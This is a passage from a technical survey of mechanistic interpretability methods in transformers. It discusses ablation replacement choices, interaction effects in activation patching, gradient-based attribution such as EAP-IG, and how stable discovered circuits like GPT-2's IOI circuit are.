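Nobody knows which of these scores is closest to the truth for a trained model, so Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers that a compiler called Tracr builds directly from a written program. One of these transformers computes, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5.

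The model has two layers, but the program uses only the first layer's MLP and the second layer's attention head. The disputed connection runs from the input directly to that head. The head uses this connection only for each token's position, which doesn't depend on what the tokens are.

- Under resampling, the connection receives its value from another prompt. The third token is still third in that prompt, so the head receives the same positional information and the output doesn't change. The connection is not part of the circuit.
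- Under zero replacement, the head loses the positional information and the output changes. The connection is part of the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues had earlier used this model to compare three circuit discovery methods. They took the circuit for zero replacement as correct, but the methods used resampling or an approximation to it, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues instead took the connections that matter under resampling as correct, and adapted the two node-based methods to work on edges. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, for this model and for one that reverses a sequence.

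The apparent failure therefore came from a mismatch between the discovery methods and the answer key. Matching the two gave perfect recovery in this small model, but it may not be enough in a trained one. The example still shows that "the circuit for this task" can be ambiguous even when every weight is known, because someone has to decide whether working out a token's position is part of the task.

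Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement partly defines the task. For IOI, they suggest using zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and means if it should only explain the choice between names. They don't recommend one default for all purposes, and the question of a default remains disputed. The suggestion about zeros seems less convincing in practice than in the toy model, because zeros also delete any other constant that later components rely on, even if it is unrelated to names.

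### How much the choice matters elsewhere

Mueller and colleagues likewise write that the other prompt "defines the task to a large extent". They used one gradient-based method to find circuits with three different replacements, then tested every circuit by resampling from a paired prompt. On their distance score, where 0 is best, the IOI circuit found in GPT-2 small with paired prompts scored 0.03. The circuits found with means and with the fitted constants described below scored 0.29 and 0.30. The scores were much closer in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, at 0.15 with paired prompts, 0.18 with means and 0.16 with fitted constants.

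Mueller and colleagues point out that circuits can be expected to do best under the replacement used to find them. They also tested the method on a model trained to implement a known IOI circuit, where they could check the connections directly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, circuits found with paired prompts scored 0.73, those found with means 0.78, and those found with fitted constants 0.77. Paired prompts therefore lost their advantage when the test did not also use them.

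Some findings hardly depend on the replacement. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits of heads and MLPs from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using zeros and then means. Across 180 combinations of model, task and circuit, the accuracy drops under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97, though one replacement could still cause larger drops than the other. This is good evidence that choosing zeros or means often doesn't change which circuits appear to matter when the circuit itself is removed. Replacing everything outside the circuit is a much larger intervention, so the replacement value could matter more.

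Sensitivity to the replacement also depends on the method. When Gong and colleagues looked for IOI's backup heads by disabling one head at a time, the ranking scored 0.60 with zeros, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with means. Their own ranking scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with every replacement.

Replacing activations with zeros can also make the wrong components look important. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested sets of attention heads by keeping them and setting all other heads to zero. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a comparison set labelled "near-zero" did better than the proposed circuit in several languages. Yet removing that comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The comparison set may have scored well because the zeros removed heads that were interfering, or because other parts of the model could do the same work. Testing what happens when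 a set is removed, as well as when it is kept, guards against mistaking a high score for evidence that the set is responsible.

### The best constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, look for a more principled way to choose the replacement. They distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one or puts it in a state that never occurred in training. The 0% accuracy on athletes' sports is an example of spoofing. To measure a component's importance, we want to count only the damage from deletion.

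Their method, optimal ablation, replaces component A with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, A = a), M(x)) over prompts x

M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x, A = a) is its output with A fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

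No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best fixed constant. A random replacement's expected damage is an average of the damage that fixed constants do, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. This proof doesn't cover resampling from a paired prompt, because that replacement depends on the original prompt and may contain information about it.

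For the median head or MLP on IOI, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as replacing activations with zeros, 18% as much as resampling from a random IOI prompt, and 33% as much as using the mean. Li and Janson attribute the excess damage to spoofing, which would mean that most of the damage in earlier measurements wasn't due to missing information. Optimal ablation did 89% as much damage as resampling from a paired prompt with new names, so pairing seems to avoid most of the problem when single components are replaced.

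The gap between replacement methods also appears for whole circuits. With 1,000 connections, the best IOI circuits under optimal ablation had 32% less KL divergence from the model than the best under paired prompts, 62% less than under means, and 88% less than under resampling. Optimal ablation also makes the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand look better. An algorithm could find circuits no larger than theirs with 84–85% less divergence under the other replacements, but only 29% less under optimal ablation. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, arguing that a careful manual analysis probably found the important components. That argument is reasonable but not decisive, since such a test should also check whether the manual circuit is complete.

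The same idea can replace noise when corrupting a prompt. Li and Janson repeated the factual recall experiment in GPT-2 XL with a fitted constant in place of the subject's embeddings. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while the highest peak under noise was 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore localized the effect more sharply, attributing less of it to layers that may not matter.

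With optimal ablation, the experimenter still has to choose the prompts and the measure of damage. The constant is fitted to the task, so it can supply anything that all the prompts have in common. If every prompt in a dataset had the answer "Paris", a constant in a late layer could produce "Paris", and the components that normally work out the answer would look unimportant. In IOI the names vary, so a constant can't supply the right one, but it can still help the model output a name. Optimal ablation therefore tends to leave the step of getting the model to output a name out of the circuit, as does mean ablation with means taken over IOI prompts.

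### Guarantees over a range of activations

Another response is to require that the circuit work for many replacements instead of looking for the best one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies this requirement to parts of a model's weight matrices. The output has to stay close to the original when the unimportant parts are turned down by different amounts, some random and some chosen by an optimiser to do as much damage as possible. This is much stricter than removing all the unimportant parts at once, but it still tests only a sample of the possible combinations.

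Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit works for every replacement in a continuous range. They start with an input x and a region Z of similar inputs, for example all images whose pixel values differ from those of x by at most ε. A circuit is patching-robust if

‖circuit(x, rest = α) − model(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the rest of the model can produce on an input in Z

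To check this, they connect two copies of the network. One copy receives an input z from the region. The other receives x, but its components outside the circuit take their activations from the first copy. A program for verifying neural networks then tries to prove that the second copy's output stays within δ of the model's for every z. To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

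They compared these circuits with ones that the same search found using only zeros or only means. The table gives the percentage of those circuits that were patching-robust, on four image datasets, and the average number of neurons or filters in each kind of circuit.

| Dataset | Robust, found with zeros | Robust, found with means | Size with zeros / means / proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46% | 33% | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 |
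| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 58% | 56% | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38% | 41% | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 |
| TaxiNet (a regression task) | 57% | 63% | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 |

The circuits found by proof are all robust by construction and about the same size as the others, but finding them took far more computation. Each search took between 3 and 90 minutes, compared with less than a second when zeros or means replaced the rest of the network. The percentages leave out cases where the verifier ran out of time (31% on CIFAR-10). All of these networks are small, with only 34 hidden neurons in the MNIST one, and verifying transformers remains difficult.

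A proof also depends on the region and the tolerance δ. With ε = 0.005 on MNIST, 87% of the circuits found by replacing the rest with zeros were robust, as were 93% of those found using means. With ε = 0.05, only about 1% of each group was robust. The circuits found by proof grew from 11.3 to 23.2 neurons over the same range of ε.

In a small region, z is almost the same image as x, so the components outside the circuit still receive nearly all the information about x and can pass it on. This may be why the circuits found by proof at ε = 0.005 are so much smaller than those found with zeros, which averaged 19.9 neurons. In a related MNIST experiment, the search once returned an empty circuit because the requirement held without any components. Testing whether a circuit can do the task alone requires a region that includes inputs that would change the answer, and proofs over regions that wide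 are harder to obtain.

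## Checking whether components interact

Suppose noising a head lowers the logit difference by 0.5. A researcher will usually take 0.5 as the head's contribution and reuse it when describing the circuit. This assumes that the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head or the rest of the prompt changed. Patching one component at a time generally doesn't test that assumption.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

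Mediation analysis, the field of statistics behind the aspirin example, separates the different ways a cause produces its effect. In patching, the cause is the change from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and the mediator is the component under study.

The total effect is the whole change in the output. Vig and colleagues measured it using the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she". This ratio became about 94 times as large when they replaced "nurse" with "man".

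The direct effect is the change in output when the prompt changes but the component keeps its old value. The natural indirect effect is the change in output when the prompt stays the same but the component takes the value it would have had under the new prompt. Pearl calls this "natural" because the system, rather than the experimenter, determines the value of the mediator (here, the component).

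In linear systems, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but in nonlinear systems they may not. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* cites Pearl and Mackenzie's example of a drug that activates a protein. The drug and the protein then attack the disease together, and neither works alone. The table compares this example with the four runs of a patching experiment.

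| Prompt | Component's activation | Run | Drug example | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Corrupted | Corrupted run | No drug, protein inactive | 0 |
| Corrupted | Clean | Denoising | No drug, protein active | 0 |
| Clean | Corrupted | Noising | Drug, protein held inactive | 0 |
| Clean | Clean | Clean run | Drug, protein active | 1 |

The total effect is 1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0. The drug's whole benefit comes from the interaction between the drug and the protein.

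### The interaction inside a patching effect

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, apply this analysis to transformers. Write Y for the score of each run. Then

denoising effect = Y_denoising − Y_corrupted

noising effect = Y_clean − Y_noising = denoising effect + interaction

interaction = Y_clean − Y_denoising − Y_noising + Y_corrupted

The denoising effect is Pearl's natural indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a different convention, calling it the "pure" indirect effect and using "natural indirect effect" for the noising effect. Noising measures the component's effect plus how much that effect depends on the state of everything else. In the drug example, denoising the protein gives 0 and noising it gives 1. Most circuit studies use noising, so their scores include the interaction.

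The interaction is zero if the score is a linear function of the residual stream that the component writes to. Otherwise, it depends on how far the two prompts move the component's output (δ_M), how far they move everything that bypasses the component (δ_B), and how sharply the score curves in between:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, averaged over the region between the four runs. As a one-dimensional example, suppose the score is the square of the stream, and the component adds 1 to the stream while everything else adds 3. The scores are 4² = 16 (clean), 1 (denoising), 9 (noising) and 0 (corrupted), so the interaction is 16 − 1 − 9 + 0 = 6. This matches the formula, since the second derivative of a square is 2 and 1 × 2 × 3 = 6.

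Prompts that produce similar activations should therefore give small interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all of GPT-2 small's attention heads by noising effect and by denoising effect, then compared the two rankings.

| Task and corruption | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word switched between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
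| Years (greater-than), first year changed to 01 | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

In larger models, the correlation was as low as 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names (GPT-2 medium) and 0.10 for the years task (GPT-2 XL). The years task changes only one number, so the amount of text that differs between the prompts poorly predicts how much the direction of patching will matter.

In an older study, Vig and colleagues found that the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which they called surprising in a nonlinear model. The similarity of their prompts may explain this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the prompts in Vig and colleagues' tests of attention heads differed by a single pronoun.

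Compiled models are also poorly suited to studying interactions. Of 129 programs compiled with Tracr, 99 had practically no interaction for any component or pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so effects mostly add. A method that does well on such models could still fail on trained ones.

### Invisible and inflated heads in IOI

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all three quantities for every head on 1,000 IOI prompts, pairing each prompt with one that had the same template but three unrelated names. The table gives some of the results in units of logit difference, with each head's rank among the 144 in brackets.

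| Head | Class | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | 0.82 (3) | 0.38 (10) | −0.44 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.00 (63) | 0.54 (5) | 0.54 |
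| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 (7) | 0.45 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 (144) | −1.25 (144) | 0.37 |

Restoring head 9.9 recovers more of the right answer than restoring any other head, but corrupting it in a clean run does little damage. Head 9.6 ranks second under denoising, yet corrupting it in a clean run improves the model's performance, so a noising map would place it among the heads that work against the right answer. Consistent with this, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested every combination of ten IOI heads in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* and found that including 9.6 can make the prediction worse, depending on which other heads are present.

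The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Head 8.6 has the largest noising effect, nearly all of it from interaction, but no visible effect under denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this pattern in the Induction, Duplicate Token and Previous Token Heads to the lack of a repeated name in the corrupted prompt. The missing names probably matter at least as much, since the Name Movers have no "Mary" to copy.

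The noising column measures what the model loses without the head on a normal IOI prompt, and the denoising column measures the effect the head's output can have on a prompt about other people, so neither column should be called the head's true importance.

### Why the obvious remedies fail

Ranking heads by denoising alone removes the interaction, but it also excludes heads that work only in combination. The published circuit's nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads are all among the top 26 heads by noising effect, but only head 5.5 is among the top 26 by denoising effect. Noising underrates other heads. Four backup heads that behave like Name Movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising, but between 15th and 128th under noising.

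Using more similar prompts shrinks the interaction, but only by testing less of the mechanism. When the names are just swapped, the noising and denoising rankings nearly agree, but all four Induction Heads drop out of the top 26 by noising effect. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second with unrelated names. Agreement between noising and denoising can therefore mean that the prompts differed too little to test some of the heads.

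Patching heads in groups captures the interactions within each group, but the group's effect still depends on whether the heads outside it are patched. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Replacing the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit has already been replaced. Because the sign of their effect changes, these 118 heads have no single contribution that a faithfulness score could measure.

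Scores for single components don't predict these group effects. On the years task, replacing the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and replacing the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

Only testing every combination of components is guaranteed to find every interaction, but 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Testing all 10,296 pairs is feasible but can miss interactions among three components. In an example from Aghilar and colleagues, the output is 1 if an odd number of three binary inputs are 1. If one input is random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the other two are, so no pair of inputs gives any information about the output. Some standard scores for pairs are correctly zero here but miss the three-way interaction. Others spread that interaction over the pairs,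 giving values of 1/4 or −1/4 to pairs that don't interact on their own.

A partial check that needs fewer evaluations is to measure each head's effect before and after disabling a chosen set of heads, as Gong and colleagues did to look for backup heads. They prove that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all interactions, of every order, between that head and the set. With the three Name Movers as the set, each of the other 141 heads has seven such interactions (three pairs, three triples and one foursome). Measuring their sum for all 141 heads takes 284 evaluations. However, the researcher has to know which set to disable, and interactions of opposite sign can cancel in the sum.

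Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that researchers should report the interaction instead of trying to eliminate it. They take this view from Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that such terms often describe something real. For example, acid reflux can inflame the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues. A doctor who knows that the effect is an interaction therefore knows that stopping the reflux can still help after the inflammation has appeared.

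The argument is persuasive for patching too, since computing the interaction takes only the four runs that denoising and noising already require. The sign of the interaction is harder to interpret. Three of the four backup heads that resemble Name Movers have negative interactions, but their noising effect is about the same whether or not the Name Movers are working, so a negative value does not by itself show that other heads can take over. The interaction shows that a head's effect depends on the rest of the model, but not on which part.

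### A difference that no single-site patch can show

Even complete data from single-site patches can leave two different mechanisms standing. Suppose component A feeds component B, so that b = 0.5a whenever B computes normally, and both are 0 in the clean run. Here are two hypotheses about the output:

- Additive: y = a + b
- Interacting: y = a + b + 2a(b − 0.5a)

| Intervention | a | b | Additive | Interacting |
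|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, let B respond | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Patch B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agreement holds for any patched value, not just 1. Patching A alone always leaves b equal to 0.5a, so the bracket is zero. Patching B alone leaves a at 0, so the whole extra term is zero. The additive hypothesis could therefore fit thousands of single-site patches perfectly and still be wrong about what happens when both components are patched.

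*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan) calculates how common such blind spots are among all hypotheses that are polynomials of degree three or less in the components' values, assuming that each component depends linearly on the ones before it. Each component's patches then lie on a straight line through the clean state. A cubic has four coefficients along each line, but all the lines share the clean state, so patching k components fixes 4k − (k − 1) = 3k + 1 coefficients.

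| Components | Coefficients in a general cubic | Fixed by single-site patches | Left undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

These percentages measure the share of possible hypotheses that the data can't separate, not how often real networks contain such an interaction. They also depend on the connection being linear. If a transformer-style normalisation step connects the two components, single-site patching can miss only terms of degree five or more, and with softmax or a gate it misses no polynomial. These nonlinear connections produce enough different combinations of A and B values to expose the extra term.

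Kadu and colleagues then checked trained models in 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B across five tasks. In each run, they patched the outputs of two attention layers and summarised each output as a single number, its contribution towards one answer over the other. No cubic interaction was completely invisible to single-site patching, because the later layer's responses scatter around the line.

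But it could often barely detect some interactions. For each run, they used the fitted connection to predict which interaction term would be hardest to detect, such as the 2a(b − 0.5a) above. In 171 of the 185 runs, that term's mean square was more than ten times larger on states from joint patching than on states from single-site patching. Since an arbitrary term can also have a ratio near ten, they compared each ratio with those of 200 random terms in the same run, and it exceeded at least 95% of them in 180 runs.

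This is good evidence that joint patching is the better way to detect the interaction, but not that the interaction exists. The calculation uses the internal states that each experiment reaches and does not test whether the outputs follow the additive rule. The analysis was post hoc, and the runs share prompts and tasks.

### The four-point test

To find out whether B's effect really changes with A, one can measure it directly. Let Y(u, v) be the score when the experimenter forces A's output to u and B's output to v, and let 0 stand for a component's clean output. The test is

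T(u, v) = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

T(u, v) is the effect of B when A has changed, Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0), minus the effect of B when A is clean, Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0). If T is zero at every tested pair of values, B's effect is the same in all the tested states of A. In the example, T(1, 1) is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the additive hypothesis and 3 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 2 for the interacting one.

Single-site patching gives only Y(0, 0), from the clean run, and Y(0, v), from patching B alone. Patching A alone doesn't give Y(u, 0), because B can change in response. The test therefore needs two more runs for each pair of values, one with A changed and B held clean, which gives Y(u, 0), and one with both changed, which gives Y(u, v).

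Kadu and colleagues applied it to IOI in GPT-2 small, with one of the four S-Inhibition Heads as A and one of the three Name Movers as B. Across three prompts, 31 of the 36 combinations of heads and prompt gave usable runs, each with 256 joint states. In the median run, the root mean square of T was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. The largest departure from additivity in a run was typically 17.4% of that effect.

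Kadu and colleagues then registered a replication on 24 new prompts from 8 templates. It required T to stay below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect in at least 7 templates, and T met both criteria in all 8. The range criterion is looser than it sounds, because 1% of the range was typically about 6.5% of the typical effect in the original runs. The researchers also chose both limits after seeing the first results. Still, the template medians were between 0.52% and 0.88% of the range, so the departures are small by any of these measures.

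It is unresolved whether these departures are larger than those for heads with no role in the task. Kadu and colleagues repeated the test with four early heads in place of the S-Inhibition Heads. The departures exceeded ten times the numerical noise in all 281 runs with S-Inhibition Heads, but in only 111 of 268 control runs. That was too few for the comparison they had registered, so under their own rules the overall result remains exploratory. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition Heads are in layers 7 and 8.

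Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic to the single-site results and used it to predict T. Its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with an error of 0.010 from simply predicting zero, so the fit could not replace running the test.

### How both IOI results can be true

The 2.62% departure and the table, in which interaction removes nearly nine-tenths of 9.9's effect, come from experiments that change different things. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the same four-term formula, except that their A is everything that bypasses the head, including the residual stream from all earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer. All of it switches to a prompt about different people. Kadu and colleagues change one S-Inhibition Head and keep the prompt the same. The interaction grows with the size of the change, so it should be much smaller in their test.

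The four-point test also fixes the Name Mover's output, which blocks the main route by which S-Inhibition Heads affect the answer. The small value of T shows that the rest of the model combines the two outputs almost additively once both are set. It doesn't show that the Name Mover's output would have stayed the same after the S-Inhibition Head changed, and Kadu and colleagues state that they didn't test this.

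Scores for pairs of heads differ for the same reason. To measure whether two heads interact, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare the effect of patching both with the sum of the two single-site effects, which are measured with later heads free to change in response to the patch. In the additive example, patching A alone gives 1.5, patching B alone gives 1, and patching both gives 2. This measure therefore gives an interaction of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, even though the output is a + b and T is zero. The −0.5 appears because patching A alone also changes B by 0.5, and the joint patch overrides that change.

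Their result for heads 8.6 and 10.7 may partly reflect this. The noising effect of 10.7 is −1.25 when 8.6 is intact and −0.62 when 8.6 has been replaced. Head 10.7 may write something different without the signal from 8.6, or the later layers may respond differently to the same output from 10.7.

Five runs are enough to distinguish these possibilities for any pair of heads: the four in the test, and a fifth that changes A and allows B's output to change as a result. The difference between the fifth run and Y(u, 0) measures how much of A's effect passes through B. T measures how much B's own effect depends on A. A researcher who wants to reuse a head's measured effect in a circuit needs both numbers, because T can be small even when changing A also changes B's output.

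## Checking whether the map is stable across prompts and samples

Each cell of a patch map is usually an average over a sample of prompts, so it is an estimate, and the same head would get a somewhat different score with other prompts. The size of the difference depends on which prompts the experimenter drew, which templates they came from, and whether the scores come from real patches or a faster approximation.

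Suppose a head's effect averages 0.10 over 100 independent prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is 0.05/√100 = 0.005, which is small compared with the effect. But researchers often generate prompts by filling names and objects into a few templates. If there are five templates, and the effect has a standard deviation of 0.04 between templates and 0.03 within them, the total standard deviation is still 0.05, but the standard error rises to √(0.04²/5 + 0.03²/100), or about 0.018. Filling more names into the same five templates would barely reduce it.

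Approximation adds an error that neither more prompts nor more templates will remove, because the score can be wrong for every single prompt.

### Estimating effects from gradients

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, and patching them one at a time is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, by assuming that the metric M changes in a straight line as an activation moves from its clean value z to its corrupted value z′:

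change in M ≈ (z′ − z)ᵀ ∇M(z)

Here ∇M(z) is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation in the clean run. One corrupted run gives every z′, and one clean run with a backward pass gives every z and every gradient. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same method to connections, using the gradient at the receiving component's input.

Attribution patching's linear approximation is unreliable when the activations differ a lot or when the metric has levelled off. Suppose the metric equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 for higher activations, and the activation is 3 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Patching the corrupted activation into the clean run lowers the metric from 1 to 0. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect.

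To fix this, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, borrowed a technique called integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over m blends of the two prompts' embeddings, x and x′:

change in M ≈ (z′ − z)ᵀ × (1/m) × sum over k = 1 to m of ∇M(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

They use m = 5 steps. If the activation in the example changes linearly with the embeddings, its values at the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the rest, so the average gradient is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. With more steps, the estimate approaches the true value of −1. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, whose gradient is zero on the clean run because the divergence is at its minimum there. EAP-IG still differs from a real patch, because blending the embeddings changes activations throughout the model at once,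 while a patch changes one activation.

*AtP* (2024) describes two ways attribution patching misses important components. The first occurs when attention is saturated, meaning a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token. The remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the computation after them. The second occurs when a component's positive and negative effects nearly cancel. The remedy is to drop some terms at random during the backward pass.

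On six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with scores from real patches, always higher than EAP's. However, EAP-IG's estimation errors were not consistently smaller, and its list of top connections matched the real one better than EAP's only for roughly the first 50. On IOI, circuits built from either approximation levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patches quickly passed 0.8. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP.

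### How the methods rank on MIB

Mueller and colleagues compared these methods on MIB. The first three columns of the table give their distance score (0 is best), and the last column gives their score for recovering a known circuit's connections (1 is best and 0.5 is chance).

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen (0.5B) | Multiple choice, Qwen (0.5B) | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
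| Real patches, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average across all models and tasks. The version that blends activations was competitive on this distance score but took longer to run.

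Real patches do surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: they used too few prompts because the method is slow, and effects measured one connection at a time don't predict what happens when many change together. The second problem also affects EAP, so it can't explain why EAP does better. The score of 0.28 on the known circuit is also worse than random, which is hard to explain by a small sample alone.

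MIB ranks methods by how well whole circuits work, so a good rank doesn't mean the individual scores match the effects of real patches. Anyone publishing the map itself still has to check its cells against those effects.

In a later competition on the same benchmark, one team dropped connections whose EAP-IG score changed sign when they resampled the prompts. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that the team's circuits matched or slightly improved on plain EAP-IG in most tests. But on multiple choice in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuits' distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. The team also changed two other steps, so neither result isolates the effect of resampling.

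### How much circuits change when the prompts do

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much scores vary from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean with real patches in GPT-2 small, and often larger than the mean with edge attribution patching (EAP).

Averaging over prompts reduces the error a lot. With 100 independent prompts, those figures imply standard errors of around 5% and 10% of the mean. But if a method then keeps only the connections above some cut-off, even small errors can change whether a borderline connection is included.

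To see the effect on circuits, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, each the size of the original set and drawn with replacement, and reran EAP-IG on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. The index averaged 0.56 across eight combinations of model and task. At that value, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. In GPT-2 small the index was 0.67 on IOI and 1.00 on subject–verb agreement, but in two Llama models with 1 billion parameters it ranged from 0.33 to 0.69.

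They conclude that circuits are harder to identify reliably in larger models. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because many of the Llama circuits hardly worked. On IOI, these circuits gave different answers from the full model on about two-thirds of prompts. Some were also tiny. When Méloux and colleagues varied the settings for one of the Llama models, its IOI circuits had between 3 and 12 connections. Swapping just one connection in a circuit of six lowers the index to 0.71.

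Paraphrased prompts and newly generated datasets gave higher averages, 0.80 and 0.79. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that the general mechanism is more robust than the particular connections. But a new dataset should vary about as much as a bootstrap sample of the same size. The circuits' error rates also differed widely between the experiments (66% versus 15% for one Llama model on IOI), so something besides the kind of resampling probably changed.

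They extracted 330 circuits for the years task from GPT-2 small while varying the method's settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections appeared in any circuit, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of them. Those seven form a stable core that is much safer to interpret than the rest of any one circuit.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose an average index of 0.8, over at least 100 resamples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only one of their eight combinations reaches it. A single threshold seems too crude for circuits of very different sizes, but the index is easy to report and quite informative.

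### When one average covers several mechanisms

Resampling can't reveal that a dataset mixes prompts the model handles in different ways. If a head has an effect of 0.4 on half the prompts and −0.4 on the other half, its average effect will stay close to zero however many prompts the experimenter adds.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues looked for such differences by tracing a separate circuit for every IOI prompt. Their prompts covered both orders of the names and 15 wordings. They traced each circuit without patching, by taking a head that attends to some token and looking for the smallest set of earlier contributions whose removal would stop the head from attending to that token.

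In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two distinct groups, depending on whether the indirect object came first or second. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed smaller groups based on the prompt's wording. An experimenter who balanced the name order but used only one wording would therefore cover the main variation in GPT-2 small but miss it in Pythia-160M.

The two families in GPT-2 small share many heads, including the Name Mover 9.9, but 9.9 receives different signals in each. When the indirect object comes second, four heads mark it with a feature that Franco and colleagues label as the second item in a pair, and 9.9 responds to that feature. When it comes first, 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The labels come from a language model and are only suggestive. The method explains where heads attend, not how much each one changes the answer, so it doesn't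 show that a patch map would differ between the families. Still, the difference in signals is a good reason to compute the two maps separately.

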